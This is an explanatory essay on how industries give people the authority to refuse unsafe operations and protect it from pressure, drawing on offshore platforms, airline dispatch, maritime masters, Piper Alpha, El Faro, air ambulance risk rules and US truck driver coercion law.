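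Companies and other commenters questioned parts of the rule while it was still a draft, and the Federal Register (2013) records the regulator's replies. One commenter suggested that the person with authority over an unmanned platform could be elsewhere, even onshore. The regulator disagreed and insisted that the person be at the site. Others pointed out that a mobile drilling rig often works over a fixed platform, which makes it unclear who is in charge of both. The regulator agreed and required companies to name one person to be in charge of the whole operation.

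### One decision-maker or two

A second decision-maker should catch some of the first one's mistakes. Suppose a captain and a dispatcher each wrongly approve one in ten unsafe flights. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both approve only one in 100.

Now suppose that pressure causes all the mistakes. On one day in five, the airline is under heavy pressure to keep to its schedule, and each signer approves half of the unsafe flights. On other days they approve none. Each signer still approves one unsafe flight in ten overall, but both approve the same unsafe flight one time in 20 (1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2). The second signature therefore halves the errors, whereas it would remove nine-tenths of them if the two signers' mistakes were independent.

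These figures are invented, but they suggest that the second person should face different pressures and have separate information. Dispatchers partly qualify, because they work away from impatient passengers and have their own view of the weather. But they work for the same airline as the captain, and they will not be on board if the flight goes wrong. According to the FAA's *AC 120-101 CHG 1*, the NTSB once recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. A dispatcher who makes such a suggestion passes schedule pressure on to the captain.

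Requiring agreement also stops more safe flights. If the captain and dispatcher each wrongly refuse 5% of them independently, together they will refuse nearly 10%. That is tolerable before departure because the aircraft stays parked if they disagree, and two-person agreement suits other decisions where doing nothing is safe. A crew in the air can't stop and wait, and arguing uses up fuel and time, so it makes sense for the captain to decide alone.

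The release rule covers only scheduled airlines. The charter captain flying to Aspen had full authority and did not need a dispatcher's agreement.

### Who may overrule a refusal

The offshore rules make it easier to stop work than to restart it. Anyone on an installation may stop work that creates an imminent danger, and the people doing it must comply at once. Only the holder of the ultimate work authority may let it resume, after deciding that the danger has passed or never existed. Somebody must record that decision in writing as soon as practicable. The holder can therefore overrule the person who stopped the work, but others can check the decision afterward.

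An airline captain's refusal is stronger, because the flight cannot leave without the signature of its pilot in command. But the release rule does not stop the airline from assigning another captain who will sign. An organisation that wants refusals to hold needs a separate rule about replacements. At a minimum, the second captain should be told that the first one refused, and why.

SOLAS protects a master's cautious decisions more than risky ones. It covers decisions that the master thinks are necessary for safety, and a master could hardly argue that safety required a shorter route through a storm. A company that thinks its master is taking too much risk can object, or tell the ship to stay in port, without breaking the rule. Port officials also keep their powers. *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions, 1997)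 put an earlier version of the rule into British law and expressly preserved the powers of harbour masters and of the pilots who guide ships.

A rule that makes "no" final but leaves "yes" open to challenge is a sensible model for other industries. People who object to giving one person the final say usually worry that the person will be reckless, while people who favour it worry that others will push the person into danger. The rule addresses both worries, but it works less well in some emergencies, where neither answer is clearly the cautious one. A captain with smoke in the cabin has to choose between landing quickly and preparing properly, and needs full authority to do either.

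### Piper Alpha: managers who waited to hear

By 1988, British law had for 17 years required every offshore installation to have a registered manager in charge. The requirement resulted from the 1965 collapse of the drilling rig Sea Gem, which killed 13 people. The inquiry had recommended that rigs have someone with the authority of a ship's master.

Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform operated by Occidental, exploded at about 22:00 on 6 July 1988 (Macleod and Richardson, *Piper Alpha*, 2018). Workers had probably restarted a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

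Two neighbouring platforms made the fire worse. Claymore, also run by Occidental, and Tartan, run by Texaco, sent their oil ashore through a pipeline that Piper Alpha shared. A valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from both flowed back to the platform and fed a fire beneath its gas pipes. The first gas pipe burst at about 22:20. Tartan began shutting down its oil production at about 22:40, and Claymore at about 23:00.

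Lord Cullen's public inquiry examined this delay. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarises the inquiry's report, explains that the managers knew Piper Alpha had a problem but not how serious it was. They assumed someone would tell them to shut down if necessary. But the explosion had cut off Piper Alpha's communications, and nobody had trained the managers for an emergency on another platform.

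The Maritime Executive's *July 6 1988 the Piper Alpha Disaster* gives a different account, in which Claymore kept pumping because its manager had no permission from Occidental's control centre to stop. The difference matters to anyone designing a similar system, because a manager who lacks permission needs more authority, whereas one who is waiting for news already has it and needs to know when to use it. The summary of Cullen's findings is the better source, and it fits the law, which had already put each manager in charge of his own platform. The two explanations may overlap, since a manager used to hearing from head office may feel he needs its permission even when he doesn't.

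An earlier shutdown would probably have helped, but only if it had come very soon. Macleod and Richardson think stopping the oil would probably have made a difference, but that the other platforms could not have released their gas fast enough to matter. They consider Piper Alpha doomed once the first gas pipe had burst. The managers on the other platforms therefore had about 20 minutes to act, with no word from Piper Alpha. A manager could have acted in that time if he had standing instructions to stop pumping whenever he lost contact with Piper Alpha, but probably not if he first had to find out what was happening.

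Putting one person in charge of all the connected platforms might not have solved this. If that person had been on Piper Alpha, the explosion would have cut off his communications along with everyone else's there. On the platform itself, 81 people died in the living quarters while waiting for instructions. In Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, a minister reports Cullen's view that instructions might have significantly reduced the deaths among those in the accommodation. Many of the survivors had made their own way to the sea. People who rely on one person's instructions also need to know what to do if that person cannot reach them.

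A Piper Alpha worker named Rae told a US National Academies workshop that Occidental normally shut the platform down for three to six weeks in summer so that crews could test its safety valves. In 1988, Rae said, demand and cash flow were too high for the company to consider a shutdown, so crews removed the valves while the platform was still producing. This is one man's account, and he may not have known all the company's reasons. If he is right, production pressure had made the platform more dangerous before any manager on shift the night of the fire had a decision to make.

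### El Faro: a master whom nobody checked

The ship El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, for San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the evening of 29 September 2015. It sank in Hurricane Joaquin on 1 October, killing all 33 people on board. Searchers later recovered the ship's voyage data recorder from more than 15,000 feet of water. The recorder held over 26 hours of data and sound, so investigators could hear much of what the officers had said on the bridge.

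NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) rules out the captain's decision to leave Jacksonville as a cause of the sinking. As at Aspen, the fatal decisions came later. The agency blamed the captain for doing too little to avoid the hurricane, not using the latest weather information and calling the crew to their emergency stations too late. According to Professional Mariner, the agency also found that he had not adequately considered his officers' suggestions.

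The NTSB's list of safety issues does not include any order or threat from the company. Nobody was restricting the captain, so the rule against restricting a master could not have helped. He may have wanted to arrive on time, or misjudged the storm. Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, said in a statement quoted by gCaptain that "we may never understand why" the captain did not heed his crew's concerns. El Faro is strong evidence that a person with full authority can be wrong while people nearby can see the danger, though it is weak evidence about outside pressure.

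The operator, TOTE Services, might also have noticed the danger. The NTSB counted the company's poor oversight and inadequate safety management among the causes. A US Coast Guard board similarly found that the company and the captain had not properly identified the risk of heavy weather in the voyage plan, and that the company gave the crew too little support during the voyage, according to FreightWaves' *USCG report blames El Faro sinking on vessel captain, crew and owner*. Professional Mariner's *NTSB’s El Faro findings emphasize captain’s errors as risk increased* reports that the captain was exempt from training in heavy-weather operations.

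A company can misuse a captain's authority as an excuse for not monitoring the ship. TOTE could have followed the storm, compared it with the ship's course and asked the captain what he intended to do without infringing his authority. US airlines have to employ dispatchers for roughly this purpose. A dispatcher watching El Faro would have had separate forecasts and no attachment to the chosen route. The captain might still not have listened, since he did not listen enough to his own officers.

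A person ashore with a direct line to the bridge could also press the captain to hurry. The company can reduce this risk by giving the job to someone who has no responsibility for the schedule and is allowed to question a decision to continue but not a decision to turn back. The officers on board also need support when they raise a safety objection. A rule could require a captain who rejects one to give a reason and report it to the person ashore. That would take a minute or two, and the captain would still make the decision.

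### Where authority gives less protection

A master can cite SOLAS when refusing an order to sail into danger, but it is harder to cite against a contract signed months earlier. CHIRP, a British charity that collects confidential safety reports, published a complaint that some contracts for ships on short sea routes required them to berth on their starboard side whatever the wind, tide or current, and that this had caused damage. Masters who called for extra tugs faced an "inquisition", and the contracts allowed the removal of masters who did not follow the charterer's instructions. The complaint came from one anonymous reporter, so it cannot show how common such contracts are, but CHIRP commented that conflicts between commerce and safety are "not uncommon".

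The International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members insure most of the world's shipping, warns in its *Guidance notes for videos* that some masters show the same reluctance to use their authority because they fear repercussions. It advises managers ashore to assure masters beforehand that the company will support them. That assurance is easy to give, but masters will probably believe it only after they have seen a colleague refuse and keep the job.

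Even a master with nothing to fear has duties that can conflict. BCFMWU's *Job Description Master* (2025), from a Canadian ferry workers' union, makes the master "the ultimate authority on board the ship", free to take any decision necessary for safety. It also makes the master the owner's direct representative, who must ensure that "the owners' interests are protected". The two duties usually agree, since owners do not want to lose their ships. They can conflict when a delay is certain and an accident is only possible, and a master who sails on in doubtful weather may then believe that duty requires it.

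The document that appoints a decision-maker can put the duty of safety first, so that the decision-maker considers the owner's finances only when choosing between safe options. It can also give a named person the duty to object, and require the decision-maker to answer any objection before going ahead.

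## Setting limits in advance and keeping the stakes from the decision-maker

A pilot with the final say can still be too eager to fly. A dying patient is probably a pilot's strongest reason to go, and US helicopter air ambulances meet such patients every day. In 2023 they carried 385,366 people from accident scenes and between hospitals, according to the FAA's *Helicopter Air Ambulance (HAA) Operations Data*. The industry protects its pilots' judgement mainly by setting limits before any patient is waiting and by keeping the patient's condition from the pilot until the pilot has decided whether to fly.

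### Dividing the decision

The hospital or the ambulance crew at the scene decides whether the patient needs to fly, and the pilot decides whether the flight is safe. *Helicopter Shopping*, a 2025 statement by ASTNA, an association of transport nurses, and five other professional bodies, explains that requesters purposely leave the patient's condition out of the first request. The pilot is still told the patient's location, weight and any special equipment needed, because these affect the flight. Dawn Mancuso, who then ran the Association of Air Medical Services, described a stricter version to Fiorino for *Triage for HEMS* (helicopter emergency medical services) (2010), in which the pilot hears only the location, and even the medical team learns the patient's condition only after the pilot has decided.

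StatPearls' *Aeromedical Transport*, a medical reference article, describes keeping patient details from pilots as accepted best practice, though the FAA's 2014 rule on air ambulances does not require it. Withholding the details probably works better than telling pilots to ignore the patient, since the pilots in Baron's simulator experiment did not notice how much a passenger had swayed them.

In 2023, helicopter pilots and their companies declined 314,339 of 733,008 requests to fly patients (43%), including more than half of those from accident scenes. The FAA figures do not include reasons. Some helicopters were presumably busy or under repair, and one patient can produce several requests, but it is still ordinary for a pilot to decline.

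### Why fix limits beforehand

Refusing a flight is much harder for a pilot at two in the morning, with a nurse on the telephone, than for a company writing its limits when nobody is waiting for a helicopter. A limit written earlier lets the pilot rely on a judgement that the patient could not have influenced. A numerical limit also makes the refusal easier to defend and easier for others to check.

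Fixed limits also stop some flights that would have ended safely. Operators made this objection when the FAA proposed minimum visibilities for helicopters in general. EGLI Air Haul described a pilot who had helped plane crash survivors trapped on a mountainside by flying in worse weather than the proposal allowed. In *Helicopter Air Ambulance, Commercial Helicopter, and Part 91 Helicopter Operations* (2014), the FAA accepted that its limits would stop some flights that operators were then making. But it had also found 49 accidents between 1991 and 2010, with 63 deaths, that the limits might have prevented. The rescue is a fair example of a valuable flight that a fixed limit can prevent, though one success can't show how often such attempts succeed.

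### What the 2014 rule requires

The air ambulance part of the rule followed 62 accidents that killed 125 people over the same 20 years. The four recurring factors were accidentally flying into cloud, losing control, hitting the ground or an obstacle, and darkness.

The first requirement sets weather minimums. Commercial helicopters flying low and by sight in uncontrolled airspace had needed half a mile of visibility by day and one mile at night. Air ambulances now need much more. The entries below give the lowest permitted cloud ceiling and visibility.

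| | Day | Night | Night, with approved night vision or terrain warning equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat country, local area | 800 ft, 2 miles | 1,000 ft, 3 miles | 800 ft, 3 miles |
| Flat country, elsewhere | 800 ft, 3 miles | 1,000 ft, 5 miles | 1,000 ft, 3 miles |
| Mountains, local area | 800 ft, 3 miles | 1,500 ft, 3 miles | 1,000 ft, 3 miles |
| Mountains, elsewhere | 1,000 ft, 3 miles | 1,500 ft, 5 miles | 1,000 ft, 5 miles |

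Pilots may use the local figures only if they have passed an examination on the area within the past 12 months. They must also find the highest obstacle on the route and plan to clear it by 300 feet by day or 500 feet at night. If the weather does not allow that, they must fly on instruments or stay where they are.

The pilot then completes and signs a written risk analysis before the first leg. It covers the route, the weather, the crew's fitness to fly and whether another company has already declined the request. The FAA estimated this would take ten minutes and considered the delay acceptable. A.L.E.R.T., a Montana service with one helicopter, objected that it already assessed risk once per shift and that doing so for every flight would slow its response without making anyone safer. The FAA replied that weather, fuel and tiredness change during a shift. Companies must keep the forms for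 90 days so they can look for trends.

Each company also chooses a level of risk above which a manager must approve the flight. Air Methods, a large operator, called this unfeasible, while its competitor PHI already did something similar. The FAA wanted a second opinion in doubtful cases, but warned that managers must not use their role to push pilots into flights the pilots consider unsafe. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained in *Aviation Safety* (2007) that independent air ambulance companies depend on patient flights for all their revenue. A manager may therefore want the flight more than the pilot does, and so should be able to veto a flight but not order one.

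Companies with ten or more air ambulance helicopters must run an operations control centre. Its specialists give pilots weather information, check the entries on the risk form, sign it alongside the pilot and follow the flight. The rule covers about 83% of the US fleet. The NTSB objected that the remaining companies would carry roughly 100,000 patients a year without a centre. The rule also exempts a group with several operating certificates and nine helicopters on each, because the FAA counts helicopters separately for each certificate.

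Many crews also follow a custom called "3 to go, 1 to say no". The pilot and both medical crew members must agree to the flight, and any of them can cancel it without giving a reason. The NTSB, however, told the FAA that medical staff could not be expected to take a meaningful part in flight safety decisions. That is a good reason not to let a nurse talk a pilot into flying, but a weaker reason to ignore a nurse who wants to stay on the ground, since a mistaken veto loses one flight. If crews give no reason, the next company to receive the request may lack safety information it needs. The crew could record a reason afterwards, provided that nobody uses it against them.

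### One night request, scored twice

Suppose a helicopter company scores each flight for risk. A pilot may accept a flight that scores up to 14, a manager must approve one that scores 15 to 20, and nobody may fly one that scores above 20. These figures are invented, and real companies use their own.

At 02:00 a hospital asks for a transfer. It is in flat country within the pilot's local area. The cloud ceiling is 1,000 feet and the visibility is four miles. The pilot has night vision goggles, so the minimums are 800 feet and three miles, and the flight is legal. The tallest mast on the route is 250 feet high, so the pilot must plan to fly at 750 feet or more. The forecast is that the cloud may drop before the return leg.

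| | Pilot knows nothing about the patient | Pilot knows the patient is a child |
|---|---|---|
| Night flight | 3 | 3 |
| Ceiling only 200 feet above the minimum | 4 | 4 |
| Cloud may come down | 4 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar landing site | 3 | 3 |
| Pilot's tiredness | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 13 |

A pilot who knows nothing about the patient reaches a risk score of 17 and has to call a manager. The manager asks what the crew will do if the ceiling drops to 700 feet while they are at the hospital. The pilot has no good answer, so they decline the flight, and the hospital sends the patient by road.

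A pilot who has heard about the child reaches a score of 13 and needs no manager's approval. The pilot has not lied, since "may come down" can be read hopefully and people often feel less tired when somebody needs them. The control specialist might question the two low scores, but a specialist who also knows about the child may be just as hopeful. Whoever checks or approves the flight should therefore be told no more about the patient than the pilot is supposed to be told.

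The whole difference came from the two items that required an opinion. The company could replace them with facts, such as the lowest ceiling in the forecast and the hours since the pilot last slept. If the ceiling had been 700 feet at the start, the minimums would have ruled out a visual flight for either pilot, regardless of the form's total.

### The accident record

Nobody can give a reliable accident rate for the early years because there were no good records of how many hours the helicopters flew. GAO counted 89 accidents and 75 deaths between 1998 and 2005. In *Medical Helicopter Accident Review*, Greenhaw and Jamali (2021) used survey estimates of flying hours to calculate an average of 3.04 accidents per 100,000 hours from 1999 to 2017. About a third of the accidents were fatal, which implies roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours.

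Operators must now report their hours. The figures below come from the 2023 data and two earlier reports to Congress, the FAA's *Collection of Data on Helicopter Air Ambulance (HAA) Operations* (2022) and FAA (2023).

| | Hours flown | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 500,691 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 518,251 | 11 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
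| 2023 | 528,313 | 6 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.38 |
| All three years | 1,547,255 | 22 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.13 |

The FAA published a fatal accident rate of 0.57 per 100,000 hours for 2023, but two accidents in 528,313 hours is a rate of 0.38. ASTNA's statement gives 2.0 to 2.5, which cannot be right for recent years because it would mean more than ten fatal crashes a year.

With only two fatal accidents, the true rate over these three years could plausibly be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.47 per 100,000 hours, if crashes happen at random. Trade association figures suggest that the upper part of that range is more realistic. Vertical Aviation International's *US helicopter industry enjoys record safe year in 2024* lists two fatal air ambulance accidents that year, and Vertical Aviation International (2025) counted two in the 12 months to September 2025, a period that overlaps with the first by three months. If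 flying has stayed near its 2023 level, two a year would be about 0.4 per 100,000 hours, still less than half the earlier rate.

The rate for all accidents is a poorer guide to decisions about whether to fly, because it includes accidents that had little to do with those decisions. In one 2022 accident, a medic's spare vaping batteries caught fire in her pocket before take-off.

Air ambulances have become safer, but the 2014 rule explains little of the early improvement. In 2008 nine fatal crashes killed 29 people, and the next nine were spread over more than four years, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2013). Better years would probably have followed one as bad as 2008 in any case. Industry representatives credited safety measures that companies had adopted voluntarily. The FAA had also raised the night weather minimums in 2009, through the conditions attached to operators' certificates,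 and by January 2009, 89% of operators already had some kind of control centre. The rule largely made existing practices compulsory, so comparing the years before and after 2014 can't show whether those practices work.

A comparison with other helicopters is more informative. Greenhaw and Jamali found that fatal accident rates for air ambulances and for other helicopters fell at about the same pace between 1999 and 2017. This is evidence against a large benefit from measures that only air ambulances adopted. The comparison could have missed a moderate benefit, because air ambulances had only three or four fatal accidents a year and most of the study period came before the rule. Night vision goggles and terrain warning systems were also spreading, and none of these figures isolates the effect of withholding patient information. The case for withholding it therefore depends on experiments such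 as Baron's and on how little burden this imposes.

The measures have not ended bad decisions. *Human Factors Analysis of Helicopter Air Ambulance Accidents, Incidents, and Events (2013-2023)* (Baumgartner, Durham and colleagues, 2024) found errors of judgement in 22 of 53 accident reports. In confidential reports that the study also reviewed, some crews said they had flown without completing the required risk assessment. Pilots often have less than ten minutes for the assessment form and all their other planning, according to the FAA's *Fast-Paced Flights, High-Stake Decisions*. In the same article Kurt Skultin, an FAA inspector and former air ambulance pilot, calls the risk analysis "a great step forward for safety".

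### What the pilot can guess

Pilots can often work out roughly what is wrong with the patient. A request for an incubator means a newborn baby, and a night call to a roadside usually means a bad crash. Angel One Transport in Arkansas carries only children, so its pilots always know the patient is a child. *Stay or Go* (2017), an article in the New Zealand aviation regulator's magazine *Vector*, describes a pilot who receives a colour code for the severity of the patient's condition but no details. A code probably affects a pilot less than a name and an age would, but it still conveys urgency.

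It also becomes impossible to hide the stakes from the pilot once the patient is aboard. A pilot writing in Vertical, a helicopter magazine, recalled landing because of weather while the medical crew worked on two dying patients. Both died, though the pilot believed they would have died anyway. Before leaving base, the crew can agree on the ceiling and visibility at which they will land or turn back, so that the pilot only has to keep to that decision.

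### When the patient's condition ought to matter

Critics of the secrecy can fairly object that the patient's condition is relevant. In 2023 there was about one fatal accident for every 190,000 patients carried. If a marginal night flight is a hundred times as dangerous, the chance of a fatal crash is about 1 in 2,000. If a crash would kill the patient and three crew, the expected loss is 4/2,000, or 0.002 lives. Counting lives alone, the flight is worthwhile if it improves the patient's chance of survival by more than 0.2 percentage points. For some patients the improvement is almost certainly far greater, and a pilot who knows nothing about them will sometimes refuse a flight that was worth the risk.

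The calculation is less decisive than it looks. The risk estimate is its least reliable figure, because the risk could be many times higher if the helicopter enters cloud. The benefit is only the difference between flying and the next best option, which may be a road ambulance or a flight two hours later. Crew members have not agreed to accept every danger that the calculation might justify. Most requests concern somebody seriously ill, so an exception to the limit for serious illness would apply nearly every night.

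It is better to weigh the benefit to patients when setting the minimums, which could be too strict as well as too lax. On the night, a doctor or coordinator who knows the patient's condition can, without telling the pilot about it, look for alternatives such as an aircraft equipped to fly on instruments or a meeting point under clearer sky.

### How minimums weaken

A weather minimum can turn into a target. When the reported weather is just above it, a manager may ask why the helicopter is still on the ground, and the pilot may feel obliged to go because the flight is legal. The risk form partly guards against this, because a legal flight can still score too high. Personal limits alone seem to be a poor defence, since nearly all the pilots in the simulator experiment went below their own.

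Better equipment may not add safety margin if the rules then allow flights in worse weather. In flat country near base, the FAA lowers the minimum cloud ceiling from 1,000 to 800 feet for flights with night vision goggles. Safety and Flight Evaluations, International, a consultancy, called the reduction inappropriate, but the FAA kept it. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the goggles help in poor visibility. A company that is unsure can buy the goggles and keep the 1,000-foot minimum.

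Waivers do the same damage more openly. When operators complained about the new general minimums for helicopters, the FAA reminded them that they could apply for a waiver if they could show that the operation was safe. Each waiver may be reasonable, but the requests come from people who want to fly, and they accumulate. Users' complaints had a similar effect on the night restriction at Aspen. An organisation can protect its limits by granting waivers only for a defined type of operation, well before anyone needs one, and with an expiry date. It should refuse any waiver requested while the helicopter is on the pad and the patient is waiting.

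## Dealing with customers who push or go elsewhere

Weather minimums and withholding patient details from pilots make it easier for them to refuse a flight, but neither restrains the customer. A customer who dislikes a refusal can threaten whoever refused or take the job elsewhere. One with enough bargaining power can write a contract that makes refusing expensive from the start. A US trucking rule is aimed at such threats, and several years of complaints can be used to judge how well it works.

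### The rule against coercing truck drivers

Truck drivers had long complained that customers set delivery times nobody could meet legally, and that drivers who objected lost loads, pay or their jobs. In 2012 Congress told the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, to stop this. FMCSA's *Prohibiting Coercion of Commercial Motor Vehicle Drivers* (2015) took effect in January 2016 and applies to shippers (who send the goods), receivers and brokers as well as trucking companies.

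FMCSA defines coercion as a threat to withhold work from a driver, or to take other action against the driver's employment, to make the driver break the regulations. Actually punishing a driver for refusing also counts. But the driver must first have said that the trip would break a rule and identified the rule "at least generally". Mentioning bald tyres or the limit on driving hours is enough, and the objection need not be in writing.

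Suppose a shipper wants a load moved 700 miles by morning. At an average of 55 miles an hour the trip takes almost 13 hours, but the driver may drive for only 11. The shipper can ask for this without breaking the coercion rule, because a request is not a threat. If the driver objects and the shipper answers that there will be no more loads, the shipper has committed coercion, even if the driver still refuses to go. The shipper has not broken the rule if the driver drives through the night without objecting.

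That gap is serious because the drivers who most fear losing work are probably the least likely to object aloud. FMCSA put the duty to object into the rule largely because of shippers' response to its draft, which had covered customers who "knew or should have known" that a trip would be illegal. Shippers' associations replied that shippers would have to question every driver about hours. They added that a shipper who sent away a driver with no hours left would be withholding work, while one who loaded the truck anyway would be helping to break the law.

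FMCSA accepted both points. A shipper may now give the load to another driver or company when the first driver cannot legally take it. The agency rejected other requests from industry, including a higher standard of proof and an exemption for threats that fail.

One shippers' group asked FMCSA about a customer who, on hearing that a driver is short of hours, says in frustration that he will never use that trucking company again. The agency called this a normal and legal response to poor service. The law protects drivers but not the companies they work for, so a customer can threaten to end a company's contract and leave the company to pressure the driver. FMCSA could then fine the company but not the customer. The agency also cannot apply the rule to government bodies, although the Department of Defense ships a lot of freight by road.

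### How often it happens, and who has paid

FMCSA estimated that there were 68.25 acts of coercion a year, based on the average number of complaints that officials upheld annually from 2009 through 2012. Over those four years, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers who report violations, found merit in 253 complaints from drivers, and FMCSA confirmed another 20 made to a government hotline.

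The figure's two decimal places are misleading. It could be too high, because some of the 253 cases may have had nothing to do with coercion. But it leaves out every driver who did not complain or could not prove the complaint. It also hardly covers customers, because OSHA's cases concerned only employers. The real number of threats could be many times larger.

Drivers complained more often once they had a rule to cite. GAO's *Motor Carrier Operations* (2023) lists 2,873 complaints from drivers between 2017 and 2021 that a truck or bus company had coerced them into committing a violation, or about 575 a year. Officials had upheld 22% of complaints in the earlier period. If the same share of the later complaints had merit, there were roughly 126 valid ones a year, though nobody has checked.

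Few of these complaints led to a penalty for coercion. Dills's *Cracks in the system*, an investigation for the trucking magazine Overdrive, counted 2,636 complaints of coercion or harassment from the start of the rule to October 2019. About 150 ended in fines. Only four of those cases cited the coercion rule itself, and two of the four were against the same trucking company under different names. A fifth case citing the rule came to light later. FMCSA told Dills that intent is hard to prove, but that its investigators often found other violations they could punish, such as excessive hours.

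So the rule may help by directing inspectors to bad companies. GAO could not test this, because FMCSA does not record which enforcement actions began with a complaint. The most common outcome for a coercion complaint was dismissal as frivolous or for similar reasons (710 cases). Another 383 complaints lacked necessary information, which suggests that some drivers lost their cases because of incomplete paperwork.

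The maximum fine was $16,000 per offence in 2015. If 5.7% of complaints end in a fine (150 out of 2,636), and each fine is for one offence at the maximum, a company can expect to pay about $900 per complaint. Cases with several violations cost more, and one 40-truck company paid over $80,000. But a late delivery to an important customer could easily cost more than $900. The driver receives none of the fine. A driver who has lost a job must apply separately to OSHA, which can order reinstatement and compensation.

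The coercion rule has been enforced even less against customers. Dills, in *Parties other than carriers now subject to enforcement under the coercion rule*, found no completed cases against brokers and ten against shippers, all of which also appeared to run their own trucks. FMCSA's enforcement director said that virtually all coercion complaints concerned trucking companies. This may partly reflect the complaint form, since GAO's description of the website does not include shippers or brokers among the kinds of business a driver could report. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) announced that the site would accept complaints against property brokers for the first time, nearly ten years after the rule took effect.

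FMCSA has no data connecting coercion with crashes, so it decided not to count coercion among the violations that weigh most heavily in a company's safety rating. The case for the rule depends on the plausible assumptions that tired drivers and faulty trucks crash more, and that threats put more of them on the road.

A driver can still use the rule on the spot. When pressured, Bob Stanton, a driver whom Dills interviewed, asks how the other person spells their last name so that he can get it right in the complaint. He said he had to go further only once. FMCSA's *FAQs* (2026) advises drivers to keep text messages and write down any threatening conversation while it is fresh. Drivers have 90 days to complain.

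### Australia's wider duty

Most of Australia takes a broader approach. Its Heavy Vehicle National Law, which Western Australia and the Northern Territory have not adopted, recognises a "chain of responsibility" that includes the employer, the scheduler, the loader, and the businesses that send and receive the goods. Since October 2018 each of them has had a duty to ensure the safety of its own transport activities, so far as is reasonably practicable. Executives must exercise due diligence to ensure that their company meets this duty.

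In the example of the 700-mile load, an Australian customer could be at fault even if the driver said nothing. Australian law forbids requests and contract terms that a person knows, or ought reasonably to know, would cause a driver to speed or to drive beyond the fatigue limits. American shippers persuaded FMCSA to drop similar wording. The Australian law also applies to demands made of another business in the chain, so a customer cannot avoid it by pressing the trucking company instead of the driver. When the duty took effect, the maximum penalty for a company that recklessly exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury was A$3 million.

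| | US coercion rule | Australian chain of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer must do | Refrain from threats | Take reasonable steps to make its own part of the transport safe |
| Must the driver object first? | Yes | No |
| Unrealistic schedule with no threat | Allowed | Can be an offence |
| Threat to the trucking company only | Not covered | Can be an offence |

The American shippers' complaint about cost is stronger here, since a customer has to think about driving times, queues at its loading dock and the contracts it signs. A small business that sends one pallet a month may have little idea what is reasonable. But the customer, not the driver, controls the loading dock and the delivery time. Two commenters on the American draft noted that it would not stop a customer from holding a driver for hours and then ordering the truck off the property when the driver had no legal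 hours left. FMCSA agreed that a receiver who does this is merely using its rights as a property owner. A duty to run the dock safely at least gives a regulator a rule to enforce.

An organiser choosing between the two designs could favour Australia's because it makes customers check a plan before anyone has to refuse it, though a wider duty does not by itself prove that the roads are safer.

### Asking until somebody accepts

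FMCSA's rule lets a customer find another driver if the first one refuses a job. That is often the right solution, because the next driver is rested. But the job can also go to whoever is least careful.

Air ambulance crews use the term *helicopter shopping* for asking one company after another until one accepts a flight that others have declined. Suppose a flight is unsafe, and each company would wrongly accept it 5% of the time. A hospital that asks one company has a 5% chance of getting an unsafe flight. If it asks up to four, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four refuse is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the chance that one accepts is 18.5%. With eight companies, the chance rises to about 34%.

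The hospital stops asking once a company says yes, so it ends up with the most optimistic judgement available, even though no company has become less careful and the hospital may have done nothing wrong. In reality, the companies use much the same weather reports and tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure is lower. If they all misjudged exactly the same flights, it would stay at 5%.

The refusals are useful evidence only to a pilot who hears about them. In an example with invented figures, one request in ten is unsafe, and companies decline 95% of unsafe requests and 20% of safe ones because of the weather. The example again assumes independent judgements.

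| Weather refusals so far | Chance that the flight is unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 35% |
| Two | 71% |
| Three | 92% |

A fourth pilot who knows nothing of the refusals starts from 10% when the true figure is 92%. To prevent this, ASTNA's 2025 consensus statement recommends that a company that declines because of weather say so, that the hospital tell every company it calls afterwards, and that each company's dispatcher ask whether anyone else has declined. The patient's condition should still be left out of the conversation, but refusals should be shared because they are information about the hazard.

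The reason a company refuses a flight matters as much as the refusal itself. If its helicopter is under repair, the next pilot can infer nothing about the weather from the refusal. But hospital staff are poorly placed to judge which reasons are relevant. Greenwood's *Helicopter Shopping and the Interfacility Transfer of Patients* quotes a letter in which the FAA asked dispatchers to pass on every reason and leave the judgement to the operator.

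### A flight that two companies had declined

Before dawn on 29 January 2019, an emergency room technician in Pomeroy, Ohio, asked two air ambulance companies to move a patient to Columbus. Both declined because of the weather, so the technician called a third, Survival Flight. Its dispatcher asked the pilot on duty to check the weather, and the pilot accepted the flight about 28 seconds later.

The first pilot's shift was ending, so another pilot took the flight. The NTSB's *Helicopter Air Ambulance Collision with Terrain* (2020) describes how she went straight to the helicopter, which was already running. Investigators found no record that she had received a weather briefing, and neither pilot had completed the required risk assessment. She flew into a band of snow, probably lost sight of the ground, and hit trees near Zaleski, killing her and the two medical crew.

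The pilot did not know that two other companies had refused the flight. Survival Flight's risk form had no entry for earlier refusals, although federal rules required the company to have a way to find out about them. When investigators scored the flight on a form with all the recommended items, its risk rating was two levels higher.

Survival Flight was more to blame than the hospital. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the company's poor management of safety, which had made skipping the risk assessment normal. Employees also told investigators that managers pressed them to take flights other operators had declined because of weather, according to iNFOnews' *Lax safety led to fatal medical air crash, investigators say*. A company like that might have seen news of two refusals as a business opportunity. A Survival Flight spokesman quoted in Claims Journal said that the crew was well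 trained and had performed all the required checks, but the NTSB's findings contradict this.

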